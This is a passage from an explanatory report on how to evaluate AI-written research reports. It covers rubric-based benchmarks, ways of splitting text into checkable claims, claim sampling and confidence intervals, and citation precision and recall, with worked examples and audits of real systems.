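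*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, relied more on professionals. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote 3,934 points for 100 tasks based on requests from Perplexity's users. A first draft took 45 to 60 minutes with help from a language model, and other experts then reviewed it. About half the points concern specific facts. Another 415 describe faults that lower an answer's score, by as much as 500 for dangerous medical recommendations.

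Perplexity's own system came first in that benchmark, with 70.5%. The company's role is a reason for caution, though its system was at one disadvantage, because any task rubric on which it scored above 90% went back for revision. Scores also depended heavily on the judge. When two other models graded the same reports, Perplexity's system scored 50.4% and 75.5%. The top four systems kept their order under all three judges, but the next two swapped places. A score of 70% is therefore useful for comparing systems under the same judge, but it doesn't mean that 70% of a report is correct.

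Survey articles, in which researchers summarise the work in their field, offer a way to use experts' knowledge without hiring them. For *ResearchQA* (2025), Yifei, Chang and colleagues used a language model to extract questions and rubrics from such articles. This produced 21,400 questions in 75 fields and 160,000 rubric points. A panel of 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, judged that 87% of the points deserved at least a sentence in an answer. About 61% of the points came from the surveys, and the model generated the rest from what it had learned in training. Rubrics generated entirely from training were less reliable: 11% of their points were empty, unclear or wrong, and some named papers that do not exist.

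Adding these rubrics to an LLM judge raised its agreement with experts' preferences from 71% to 74%, while experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. The gain is modest, and as Hwang and colleagues pointed out, preferences are a poor test of coverage. When the researchers compared coverage ratings directly, their LLM grader marked points as completely covered 26.0% of the time, and the experts 12.3%. A rubric based on a survey also can't be more current than the survey. One based on a 2020 review of ADHD medications could not include the 2024 study that complicates the earlier finding.

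ScholarQA-CS2 builds its rubrics without human authors. A model extracts important points from ten systems' answers to the same question, merges duplicates and marks each point as critical or valuable. Critical points count double. For 25 questions, Hwang and colleagues had their five annotators compare these rubrics with human-written ones and with others that a model had written by a more common method. The ScholarQA-CS2 rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, the other model-written ones 40% and the human-written ones 28%.

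That is a surprisingly strong result for the models, but the annotators ranked rubrics on coverage and usefulness and did not verify that every point was true. Even with pooling, the rubric will probably miss any fact that all ten systems miss, just as both answers about baldness missed genetics. If several systems repeat the same mistake, it could end up in the rubric, and correct answers would lose marks for omitting it.

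Systems that contribute answers to the pool also gain an advantage. Bragg and colleagues rebuilt the rubrics five times, each time leaving out one system's answers. Three of the five lost an average of 2.5 points on coverage when their own answers were left out, and the other two lost less than one. With only four systems in the pool, the average loss was 5 points. An evaluator who adds a new system to an old comparison should rebuild the rubrics or allow for this difference.

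In *RubricBench* (2026), model-written rubrics did worse, with the best method recovering only 53.8% of the points in human-written rubrics. In one case, the request could not be carried out in full, and the human rubric required the answer to say so. The model's rubric instead listed technical features, such as particular software libraries. Under that rubric, a misleading answer that claimed to be complete was accepted and an honest one was rejected. Because the comparison treats the human rubric as the standard, models get no credit for good points that people overlooked. Even so, the omission in this example is a serious failure, because the missing point decided which answer was acceptable.

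### One rubric applied to Report A

Suppose Report A answers the question "Do ADHD medications raise the risk of heart disease in adults?" An expert has written the five-item rubric below, and a non-expert grades the report against it. The weights use Sharma and colleagues' scale of −5 to 5.

| Point | Weight | Verdict on Report A | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the 2011 finding of no increase in serious cardiovascular events | 4 | Satisfied | 4 |
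| Reports the 2024 finding of a modest increase in cardiovascular disease over a longer follow-up | 5 | Not satisfied | 0 |
| Distinguishes short-term from long-term use | 3 | Partially satisfied | 1.5 |
| Mentions monitoring of blood pressure and heart rate | 3 | Satisfied | 3 |
| Makes statements about heart risk without citing a source | −4 | Partially satisfied | −2 |

The score is the sum of the marks divided by the sum of the positive weights:

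S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ(positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of a point, and mᵢ is 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. Report A receives 6.5 of 15 marks, or 43%. If it had reported the 2024 finding, it would have received 11.5 marks, or 77%. The grader did not need to know about this study, because the expert had already put it in the rubric.

The score also depends on how the grader counts partial credit. If "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied", A loses 1.5 marks for the third point but no longer loses 2 marks for the fifth. Its score rises to 7 out of 15, or 47%, even though the rule was meant to be stricter.

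Suppose the four false claims in Report A are the wrong number of patients in the 2011 study, the wrong year for a regulator's warning, an inflated prescription figure and an incorrect description of how one drug works. None of the five points covers these facts, so correcting all four errors would leave the score at 43%.

### Omissions and unlisted errors

A rubric is probably the best tool a non-expert has for finding omissions, because it lists what the answer should include. Yifei and colleagues used theirs to measure what research systems tend to leave out. The best system they tested, from Perplexity, covered 75% of the rubric content on average, but it did not fully address 52% of the points about limitations or 89% of those that required a particular paper.

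Long reports have an advantage on coverage, as they do in votes. Yifei and colleagues had asked for answers of about 250 words. When they removed that limit, the same Perplexity system's answers grew from 267 to 1,431 words and its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. Some of this gain is legitimate, but errors in the extra text don't lower a coverage score unless a rubric point penalises them. Report B has twice as many claims as Report A, so it would have more chances to earn marks, and its four false claims wouldn't lower its score if they concerned matters outside the rubric.

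In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics miss factual errors. They copied 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each copy, such as names, dates and years, with plausible falsehoods. An LLM judge then scored both versions. When the judge used rubrics that a model had written from the question and search results, the original report failed to outscore the altered copy in 13.2% of pairs.

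The team halved this failure rate, to 6.1%, by finding evidence before writing the question and rubric. Their method breaks a broad topic into narrower questions, finds documents that answer each one, and then writes the research question and its rubric together, so the rubric's points refer to specific evidence. This suits a benchmark, whose designers can choose the questions, but an evaluator who starts with someone else's question would have to adapt the method.

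Even the 13.2% figure probably understates the problem in ordinary use. The test counted a success whenever the true report scored higher than the false one, even by one mark, and each false report contained at least three errors. An evaluator usually has only one version of a report and couldn't tell from a slightly lower score that anything was false, let alone which claim.

Adding general points that apply to any report is a partial remedy. *RubricAtlas* (2026) has ten, covering faults such as inconsistent comparisons, missing steps in an argument, overstated causes and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. A careful reader can find many of these faults without outside knowledge. Two LLM judges ranked systems similarly on overstated conclusions (correlation 0.91), but their agreement on the general points for individual questions never exceeded a kappa of 0.29. As Hwang and colleagues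 found with votes, the average gives some information about a system, but the verdict on a single report is unreliable.

A judge can also depart from the rubric. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a study of models that grade research reports, 63.5% of the judges' errors came from assessing features unrelated to the rubric's main points. Another 7.7% came from gaps in the judges' knowledge, including cases where they treated true facts as invented. Scoring reports one at a time also produced many ties and reversed rankings, even when the reports clearly differed in quality. An evaluator who only needs to know which report covers more may therefore do better to show the judge both reports with the rubric. To find Report A's four false claims, the evaluator has to start from the claims in the report, because the rubric contains only what its author expected.

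## Splitting the answer into claims and choosing which to check

Some sentences in a report contain no claims and others contain several, so an evaluator has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. That decision can change the score a great deal. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) checked the same AI-written biographies five times with the same program, changing only how they split the text and how much context they added to each claim. The average share of supported claims ranged from 33.0% to 47.7%.

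### From sentences to claims

Most methods follow similar steps. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) have a language model find the checkable part of a sentence, add missing context, note relations such as cause or time, and only then split the sentence into claims. An evaluator can follow the same steps by hand.

The first step is to remove text that makes no checkable claim, such as headings and opinions. Doing this consistently takes some practice. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had three annotators sort 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.44 when they began practising, but it had reached 0.72 by the last round. About 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. Some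 sentences only need trimming. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the numbers are checkable but "iconic" is not. A list item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a description of what a company did, and the evaluator may have to read the line that introduces the list to find out.

The next step is to replace pronouns and restore missing context, so that a checker can understand each claim alone. Missing context can be hard to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulation clashed with the host's free-market views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker who found Smith opposing regulation of healthcare might mark it false, even though the original sentence is true. They suggest writing a second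 version of the claim with as much context as possible, looking for evidence on both versions, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts match, the missing context did not affect the result.

Splitting comes next. Suppose a report on congestion charges contains this invented sentence: "In cities of more than a million people, they cut traffic by 15%, mainly because drivers switched to buses." It has a number, a condition and a causal statement, and "they" refers to the charges. A good split gives three claims:

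- In cities of more than a million people, congestion charges cut traffic by 15%.
- In cities of more than a million people, some drivers switched to buses after congestion charges began.
- In cities of more than a million people, the switch to buses was the main reason congestion charges cut traffic.

A bad split of the same sentence might give five:

- They cut traffic.
- Traffic fell by 15%.
- Some cities have more than a million people.
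- Drivers switched to buses.
- Buses are a form of transport.

Suppose that some drivers did switch to buses, but most of the fall in traffic came from people who stopped making the trip. The good split scores two out of three, and the evaluator can see that the causal claim failed. The bad split can score five out of five, because it contains no causal claim and two of its items would be true in any report. It also drops the condition, so a checker who looked up a small town where traffic fell by 5% might reject "Traffic fell by 15%", even though the report never made that claim about small towns.

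Programs do produce claims like these. One method tested by Wanner and colleagues extracted "The time period of the mid-1990s refers to the years around 1995" from a sentence about Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List*.

The last step is to remove duplicates. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that Biden is a human. Their program keeps a set of claims in which none follows from another, and it favours informative ones by giving each claim c a weight:

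w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of things true of almost anyone, such as "this is a person", and P is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is given that list. A nearly certain claim has a weight near 0, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6.

In ordinary text, duplicates may not affect the score much. When Wanner and colleagues applied Core to a plain split of their biographies, it removed almost half of the claims, but the score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The drop was larger, from 44.6% to 40.9%, when they added context before splitting, probably because the same added facts then appeared in several claims. An evaluator working by hand should also watch for repetitions that drop a qualifier. For example, the claim "congestion charges cut traffic by 15%" in the report's summary would be broader than the original and would need its own check.

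### What the main methods changed

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the score on which most later methods build. They split a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculate:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

"Supported" here means supported by one chosen source. The team tested the method on AI-written biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single verdict on each of those sentences would not have shown which facts were unsupported.

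The formula weights every fact equally and assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. Both assumptions are reasonable for a biography but poor for a research report, where one error can undermine the recommendation and good sources often disagree. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a system can raise it by saying less.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed what counts as a claim by extracting only verifiable ones, each describing a single event or state together with the times, places and other details that identify it. The model receives up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it splits. Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to those of SAFE in 334 of 360 judgements. SAFE reused FActScore's splitting instructions and had produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses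 VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

VeriScore also rewards answers for containing more supported claims. With S supported claims out of C, it calculates:

P = S / C, R = min(S / K, 1), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the median number of claims in the answers being compared. Suppose sources support every claim in the two invented reports from earlier except the four false ones in each. Report A has 36 supported claims out of 40, Report B has 76 out of 80, and K is 60. P is 90% for A and 95% for B, but R is 60% for A and 100% for B, so the final scores are 72% and 97%. Most of that gap comes from length. An evaluator who wants to know how often a report is wrong should report P on its own.

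Claimify, the method Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, leaves out sentences that it can't interpret with confidence. One of their examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies made both kinds of progress, or that each made one. If the surrounding text doesn't settle which, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any part that is clear.

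Even so, Claimify captured 87.6% of the checkable information in the Copilot answers, compared with 56.1% for VeriScore. About 99% of the claims from both methods followed from the text, so VeriScore's claims were faithful but incomplete. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the judging, although the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

Leaving out unclear sentences spares the checker from guessing, but it also means a vague report gets fewer checks. The evaluator should therefore state, alongside the score, how many sentences were too ambiguous to check.

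### Faithful or self-contained

Added context makes a claim easier to understand, but it can also introduce something the report didn't say. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a core fact from its qualifiers to limit this problem. One example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps this as one claim, which fails completely even if only the year is wrong. TriQua stores the population as the core fact, with the year and the exclusion as two qualifiers. The search for evidence uses all three together, but each is scored separately, so a wrong year loses one point out of three.

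The team compared TriQua with VeriScore and with RefChecker, an older method that breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object. A language model, Qwen3.5, judged the claims extracted from 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects ranging from business to virology.

| Method | Claims faithful to the text | Claims that are self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 97.0% | 98.0% |
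| TriQua | 98.5% | 95.4% |

TriQua was more faithful than VeriScore but less self-contained. Liu and colleagues inspected the results and found that VeriScore sometimes added context that wasn't in the source text. A second judge, GLM-5, ranked the three methods in the same order as the first had on each measure. But the gaps between TriQua and VeriScore are only 1.5 and 2.6 points, and no human annotators confirmed them. On simple biographies, all three methods scored above 97% on both measures.

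Whether missing context or added content is the worse error in an extracted claim depends on who checks it. A person with the report open can look up missing context but may never notice that a claim includes something that isn't in the report. A program that sees only the claim can't recover the context, so it needs self-contained claims more.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this trade-off by keeping the original sentence and looking more closely only at complicated ones. Its program maps the links between the people, places, quantities and other entities in a sentence. If some entities have no link to the rest, or if the two most distant entities are more than three links apart, the program checks each link separately. It then rewrites only the unresolved parts as new claims. In the invented sentence about traffic, the program might link cities to charges,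 charges to traffic, traffic to drivers and drivers to buses. Cities and buses would then be four links apart, so the sentence would get the closer check.

ElementCheck checked an average of 17.5 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 33.6 claims and SAFE checked 94.0. ElementCheck's rule for choosing complicated sentences to check more closely contributed little to its accuracy. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when Wang and colleagues chose the same share of sentences at random, by length or by number of entities.

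### Small facts or whole sentences

Splitting an answer into small facts lets the evaluator locate an error and still give credit for the rest of the sentence, but the facts can lose qualifiers, and trivial truths can raise the score. Magomere and colleagues found that FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, compared with 8.1 for their own method. In samples they rated by hand, FActScore's claims covered the original sentences well but almost always overlapped with one another. Some statements can't be divided without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Separate facts about Johnson and impeachment would leave out the precedent.

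Huang and colleagues had annotators check whole sentences in deep research reports, with the full report for context, to avoid errors introduced by splitting. A sentence failed if any part of it failed. Checking whole sentences keeps every qualifier but makes the error rate look much higher. If a sentence contains 4.4 facts and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole sentence is right only 0.95^4.4, or 80%, of the time, so a 5% error rate for facts becomes 20% for sentences.

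The same arithmetic can convert an error rate for sentences into one for small facts. The 27.0% of sentences that Huang and colleagues found unsupported would correspond to about 7% of small facts, or more if errors tend to occur in the same sentences. This conversion is rough because reports on technical subjects may contain more or fewer facts per sentence than ChatGPT's biographies. But it shows why an error rate means little unless the evaluator says what was counted.

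In at least one test, partial credit brought scores closer to human ones. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores for 157 biographies with scores based on human verdicts. The average difference was 8.2 points when each qualifier counted separately and 9.2 points when a fact and its qualifiers counted as one claim. But the human scores were also counts of small facts, which favours methods that count in a similar way.

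For most research reports, a sensible compromise is to keep qualifiers attached and split a sentence only where one part could be false while another is true. A short claim may not need splitting when the evidence is already at hand, since Liu and colleagues got their best results on such claims by checking them whole. An evaluator comparing several reports should split them all the same way.

### Choosing a sample

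At 25 minutes a claim, checking a report with 400 claims would take about 167 hours. To estimate how often the report is wrong, the evaluator should number all the claims and draw a random sample, with each claim equally likely to be chosen. Checking the first 40 would be easier but probably misleading. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, for all three systems they tested.

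A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but with 40 claims it is not a precise one. If the true rate is p and the sample contains n claims, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true error rate of 10% and 40 claims, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The table shows the range of true error rates compatible with each result, at 95% confidence. It uses Wilson's method, which works better for small counts than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

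| False claims found in a sample of 40 | Estimated error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
| 2 | 5% | 1–17% |
| 4 | 10% | 4–23% |
| 10 | 25% | 14–40% |

Even if a sample contains no errors, the true error rate could therefore be almost 9%. Halving the standard error requires checking four times as many claims. An evaluator would need to check about 430 claims from each of two reports to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% error rate from a 5% one. These ranges apply when the sample is a small part of a long report. Report A has only 40 claims, so checking all of them would leave no sampling error, although the checker could still make mistakes.

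An evaluator rating a system needs several reports, and claims from the same report are not independent. They often rely on the same sources, so one misunderstanding can cause several errors. For this reason, Huang and colleagues calculated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole reports from the 15 in their test set, instead of treating every claim as a separate observation. With time for 600 checks, an evaluator will usually learn more about a system from ten claims in each of 60 reports than from 40 claims in each of 15.

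### Looking for serious errors

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find particular errors. If a report contains 400 claims, a random sample of 40 has only a 10% chance of including any given claim, even one that the whole conclusion depends on. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled claims by importance and risk.

One method is to rate each claim's importance from 5, for a claim without which the main conclusion fails, to 1, for something irrelevant, and then set a quota for each level. For example, a sample of 40 claims could include 16 from level 5 (40%), 14 from level 4 (35%), 8 from level 3 (20%), 2 from level 2 (5%) and none from level 1. If a level has too few claims, the spare places go to the other levels. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker has marked as unsupported or doubtful are more likely to be selected. A non-expert can probably rate importance reasonably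 well, because it depends mostly on how the report's argument fits together.

A sample that favors doubtful claims can't be used directly to estimate a report's error rate. Suppose an automatic checker marks 100 of a report's 400 claims as doubtful, and 30% of these are false, compared with 4% of the rest. The report then has 42 false claims, an error rate of 10.5%. If each doubtful claim is three times as likely to be selected as any other claim, doubtful claims will make up about half of the sample, and about 17% of the sampled claims will be false. Combining this sample with a random one would still overstate the error rate, giving a figure between 10.5% and 17% that depends on the size of each sample.

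The evaluator can correct for this by giving less weight to claims that were more likely to be selected. In the example, doubtful claims make up a quarter of the report, so the corrected rate is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 4%, or 10.5%. But the evaluator has to know every claim's chance of selection, and the correction can't cover claims that had no chance, such as those at importance level 1.

It is simpler to draw two samples and report them separately. The random sample gives an estimate of the error rate, and the targeted sample adds to a list of serious errors. If the targeted sample shows that the report's main recommendation rests on a false claim, that error goes at the top of the list, but the estimated error rate stays the same.

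## Checking a claim against the source it cites

After listing the claims, the evaluator can check each one against the source it cites. This is the step non-experts can do best, because the evidence for the verdict is in the report and the source, and a second reader can repeat the check.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, gave the task to 34 crowd workers who had passed a short qualification test. For each sentence, the workers considered whether it would still be correct if it began with "according to the cited pages". In a sample of 250 answers that three workers each judged, pairs of workers agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. Workers took about four minutes to judge a whole answer, including rating its fluency and usefulness. Those answers were much shorter than a research report. A report that cites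 technical articles will take longer to check, and workers will more often be unable to tell whether a citation supports its sentence.

### From the reference to the passage

The evaluator must first confirm that the source exists. Following the web address and searching for the exact title and authors is usually enough. If the address is dead, a search may show that the page has moved, and a web archive may hold an old copy. The evaluator should record a close match as a real source with a faulty reference, which is less serious than an invented source.

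A report on AI agents that the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025 would have failed this check. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 citations and announced in June 2026 that only five accurately matched their sources, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). According to the website Enterprise DNA, 28 of the other 40 reworded the title of a real source and made up some of the details. So the 40 fake titles reported in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* don't mean that 40 sources were missing.

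The text had problems too. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed the report's accounts of how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. Nobody has confirmed how much KPMG relied on AI to write the report. Another firm, EY Canada, recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found fault with up to 60% of its references, according to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*. Looking up 45 titles takes a few hours at most and requires no knowledge of AI agents.

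The evaluator then opens the source. If it is behind a paywall, they can look for a free version, such as an author's draft, and should note which version they read. An abstract may be enough to confirm the main finding but often leaves out the conditions attached to it. Web pages change, so it helps to save a dated copy.

Once the page is open, the evaluator can quickly see whether it covers the right topic. The title alone is a poor guide. *SurveyGraph* (2026) describes a test in which a program compared each of 160 sentences from AI-written literature surveys with the titles of two papers, one that the sentence cited and a similar one that it didn't. The cited title was the closer match only 45% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

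The evaluator then has to find the passage that bears on the claim. Searching for the claim's numbers, names and unusual words works well, as long as the evaluator also tries synonyms. The paragraphs on either side matter too, as they did in the Chinese judgment about a "gift contract". Liu and colleagues asked their workers to copy out the smallest set of sentences that justified each verdict. This is a good habit because it lets someone else review the decision in seconds.

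The last step is to compare the passage with every part of the claim. Suppose a report states that "in cities of more than a million people, congestion charges cut traffic by 15%", and the cited study contains this sentence: "In the first year, the number of cars entering the charging zones of the three cities fell by 15%." (Both are invented.)

| Part of the claim | What the passage contains | Match |
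|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | Yes |
| Traffic fell | Cars entering the charging zones fell | Narrower |
| Cities of more than a million people | Three cities, with no populations given | Unclear |
| No time limit | The first year only | The claim dropped a condition |
| The charges caused the fall | The fall followed the charges | Only if the study ruled out other causes |

The passage supports only part of this claim, but someone who checked only the number would have accepted all of it. Dates are just as easy to overlook. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, the claim about the British competition inquiry was right except for the date, and the correct date was in a timetable on the cited page.

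AI tools may help with this comparison. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a test in which the developers pointed citations in a machine-learning paper at the wrong sources and widened some of its claims, for example by extending a result on one dataset to two. They left the numbers unchanged, so comparing figures would not have exposed the errors. In each of three runs, AI auditors caught every planted error. They wrongly flagged two of the unaltered claims and none of the unaltered citations. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this result supports using such a tool to decide what to check first.

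### Closed pages and partial support

Checkers need more options than yes and no to record the result. Liu and colleagues gave their workers six: full support, partial support, no support, page not accessible, a source that both supports and refutes the statement, and a statement too unclear to judge. A seventh is worth adding for claims supported by another source in the same report. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of claims were supported by a source cited elsewhere in the answer. In such cases, a reader who follows the citation won't find support for the claim, even though the system had evidence for it.

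Researchers disagree about what to do with pages they can't open. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of public AI search and research systems, left out web addresses that returned an error or a paywall, roughly 15% of the total. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) counted such pages as broken links. The grading instructions in *ResearcherBench* (2025) label claims that cite them "unknown". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using the page text that the research system had saved while it worked. This is the best solution for an evaluator with access to the system's logs. Otherwise, "unknown" is the most accurate label, because a paywalled page may fully support the claim.

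How partial support is counted can change the score even more. *SurveyGraph* reports a small check in which sources fully supported 15 of 24 sentences, partly supported seven and did not support two. It gives the result as 91.7% "supported-or-partial", but counting only full support gives 62.5%. *ResearcherBench* has its judge answer "yes" if the source contains the claim "entirely or partially", so the final score doesn't separate full from partial support.

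A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still be correct, because two sources can each cover half of it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Under their rule, a partly supporting citation counts as correct only if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone.

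### Citation precision and recall for Report A

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of claims that are supported by their citations. An evaluator needs both, because a report could achieve high recall by attaching dozens of mostly irrelevant sources to every sentence, or high precision by citing sources for only its two safest claims.

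Report A has 40 claims. It cites sources for 30 of them, with 36 citations in total. Suppose the evaluator finds that the sources fully support 21 claims and that 27 citations support the claim they are attached to:

Citation precision = 27 / 36 = 75%

Citation recall over all claims = 21 / 40 = 52.5%

Citation recall over cited claims only = 21 / 30 = 70%

Both recall figures are correct, and they differ only because the 52.5% counts the ten claims without a citation and the 70% leaves them out. Readers can use the first figure to judge how much of the report they can trace to a source, and the second to judge how far to trust a claim that has a citation. Anyone who publishes a recall score should therefore state the denominator. An uncited claim fails only because the report offers no evidence for it, so the evaluator will have to look elsewhere to find out whether it is true.

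Evaluators also need to state how they score paywalled pages and partial support. Suppose that the nine cited claims that failed have one citation each, and that three of these citations lead to paywalled pages, four give partial support and two give none. The same 36 checks can then produce any of the scores below.

| Counting rule | Recall, all claims | Recall, cited claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
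| Full support only, closed pages fail | 52.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Full support only, closed pages left out | 56.8% | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| Partial support passes, closed pages fail | 62.5% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Partial support passes, closed pages left out | 67.6% | 92.6% | 93.9% |

A developer could advertise 93% and a critic could publish 52.5% without either making an arithmetic mistake. The strictest rule is the best default for a headline figure, with the numbers of partial and unopened cases beside it so that readers can calculate the figures under the other rules.

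The evaluator also has to decide which claims a citation covers, because writers often put one reference at the end of a paragraph. Onweller and colleagues apply such a reference to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Han and colleagues have a model find the earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on, even in a previous section, and pass the claim only if a source cited there supports it. Both methods count some uncited claims as cited. If five of Report A's ten uncited claims were matched to a citation in this way and three of them passed, recall over cited claims would be 24 out of 35, or 68.6%, and recall over all claims would rise to 60%.

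DeepTRACE's "citation accuracy" is the same as citation precision, but its "citation thoroughness" differs from citation recall. To calculate thoroughness, DeepTRACE counts every pairing of a statement with a listed source that supports it, then finds the share of those pairings that the report cites. If three listed sources each support a statement and the report cites one of them, the statement counts fully towards recall, but only one of its three pairings counts towards thoroughness.

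### What audits of real systems have found

In spring 2023, Liu and colleagues ran one of the early large audits, putting 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%. YouChat had the lowest, at 63.6%, and its recall was only 11.1%.

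Workers rated the answers' usefulness before they saw any citations, and engines with less precise citations tended to get higher ratings. YouChat had the highest average for usefulness and Bing Chat the lowest. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness. That value matches a correlation calculated from only the four engines' averages, and the usefulness averages ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 on a five-point scale. The correlation doesn't show that the more useful of two answers from the same engine has worse citations.

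A plausible reason for the pattern is that Bing Chat tended to copy or closely paraphrase its sources, which almost guarantees that they support what it says. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The citations were correct, so an evaluator who relied on precision alone would have rated the answer highly even though it didn't address the question.

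In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine systems. Among the deep research versions, citation accuracy still ranged from 50.3% for Gemini (40.3% in the paper's text) to 79.1% for GPT-5. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity.

Perplexity's citation accuracy was 58%, which seems inconsistent with how few of its statements were supported. A statement with an accurate citation counts as supported, so most of the accurate citations must have been attached to sentences that the judge considered irrelevant to the question, unless results differed greatly between answers in ways the averages don't show. An LLM judge also made the roughly 80,000 decisions about support, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on a sample of 100. The audit is good evidence that systems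 differed greatly, but the individual percentages are less reliable.

### Testing the results of *Cited but Not Verified*

Onweller and colleagues, who work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, published a widely quotable result in May 2026. They had 14 models write cited reports and ran three checks on each citation: whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether it supported the facts. LLM judges made the last two decisions. Some of the results were:

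| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked at least 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but fact-check scores ranged from 24% to 77%. Someone who clicked on a few citations and saw relevant pages would be far too confident. That lesson is probably right, and the order of the steps reflects it, but several details of the method could have made the fact-check scores too low.

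The fact check measures whether the cited source supports each claim, although the paper calls this factual accuracy. A claim fails if the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. A true claim therefore fails if it cites the wrong source or if the judge can't find the supporting passage.

The judge may not have had the whole source, either. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, about 800 words. They don't give a limit for the fact check. If they cut pages to the same length there, that could explain much of the pattern in the table, because the opening of a page usually reveals its topic, while a statistic may come much later. The score could also be lower because one citation was applied to all the uncited sentences before it, since the writer may not have meant it to cover them all.

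The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but published no agreement rate, so it is hard to tell how often the judge was wrong. Even if they had agreed with 45 of 50 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate would be 79% to 96%.

The paper also mentions 130 research questions, but each model seems to have been given only about 30. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, and several of these shares are impossible with 130 questions.

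Hirsch and colleagues got much higher scores with a different method. They tested AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, on 50 questions from one of the two benchmarks that Onweller and colleagues used. They measured a citation precision of 87.6% using the page text from the system's own logs. AI-Q may cite better than the 14 models, and the two teams used different judges, but the gap is still a reason not to quote "24% to 77%" as the accuracy rate of AI reports. An evaluator who wants to use a similar tool could check 30 of its failing verdicts against the full sources by hand.

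Most surprisingly, scores fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The average drop, which the paper gives as "42%", is 42 percentage points, and it combines two very different drops of 61.9 and 22.1 points.

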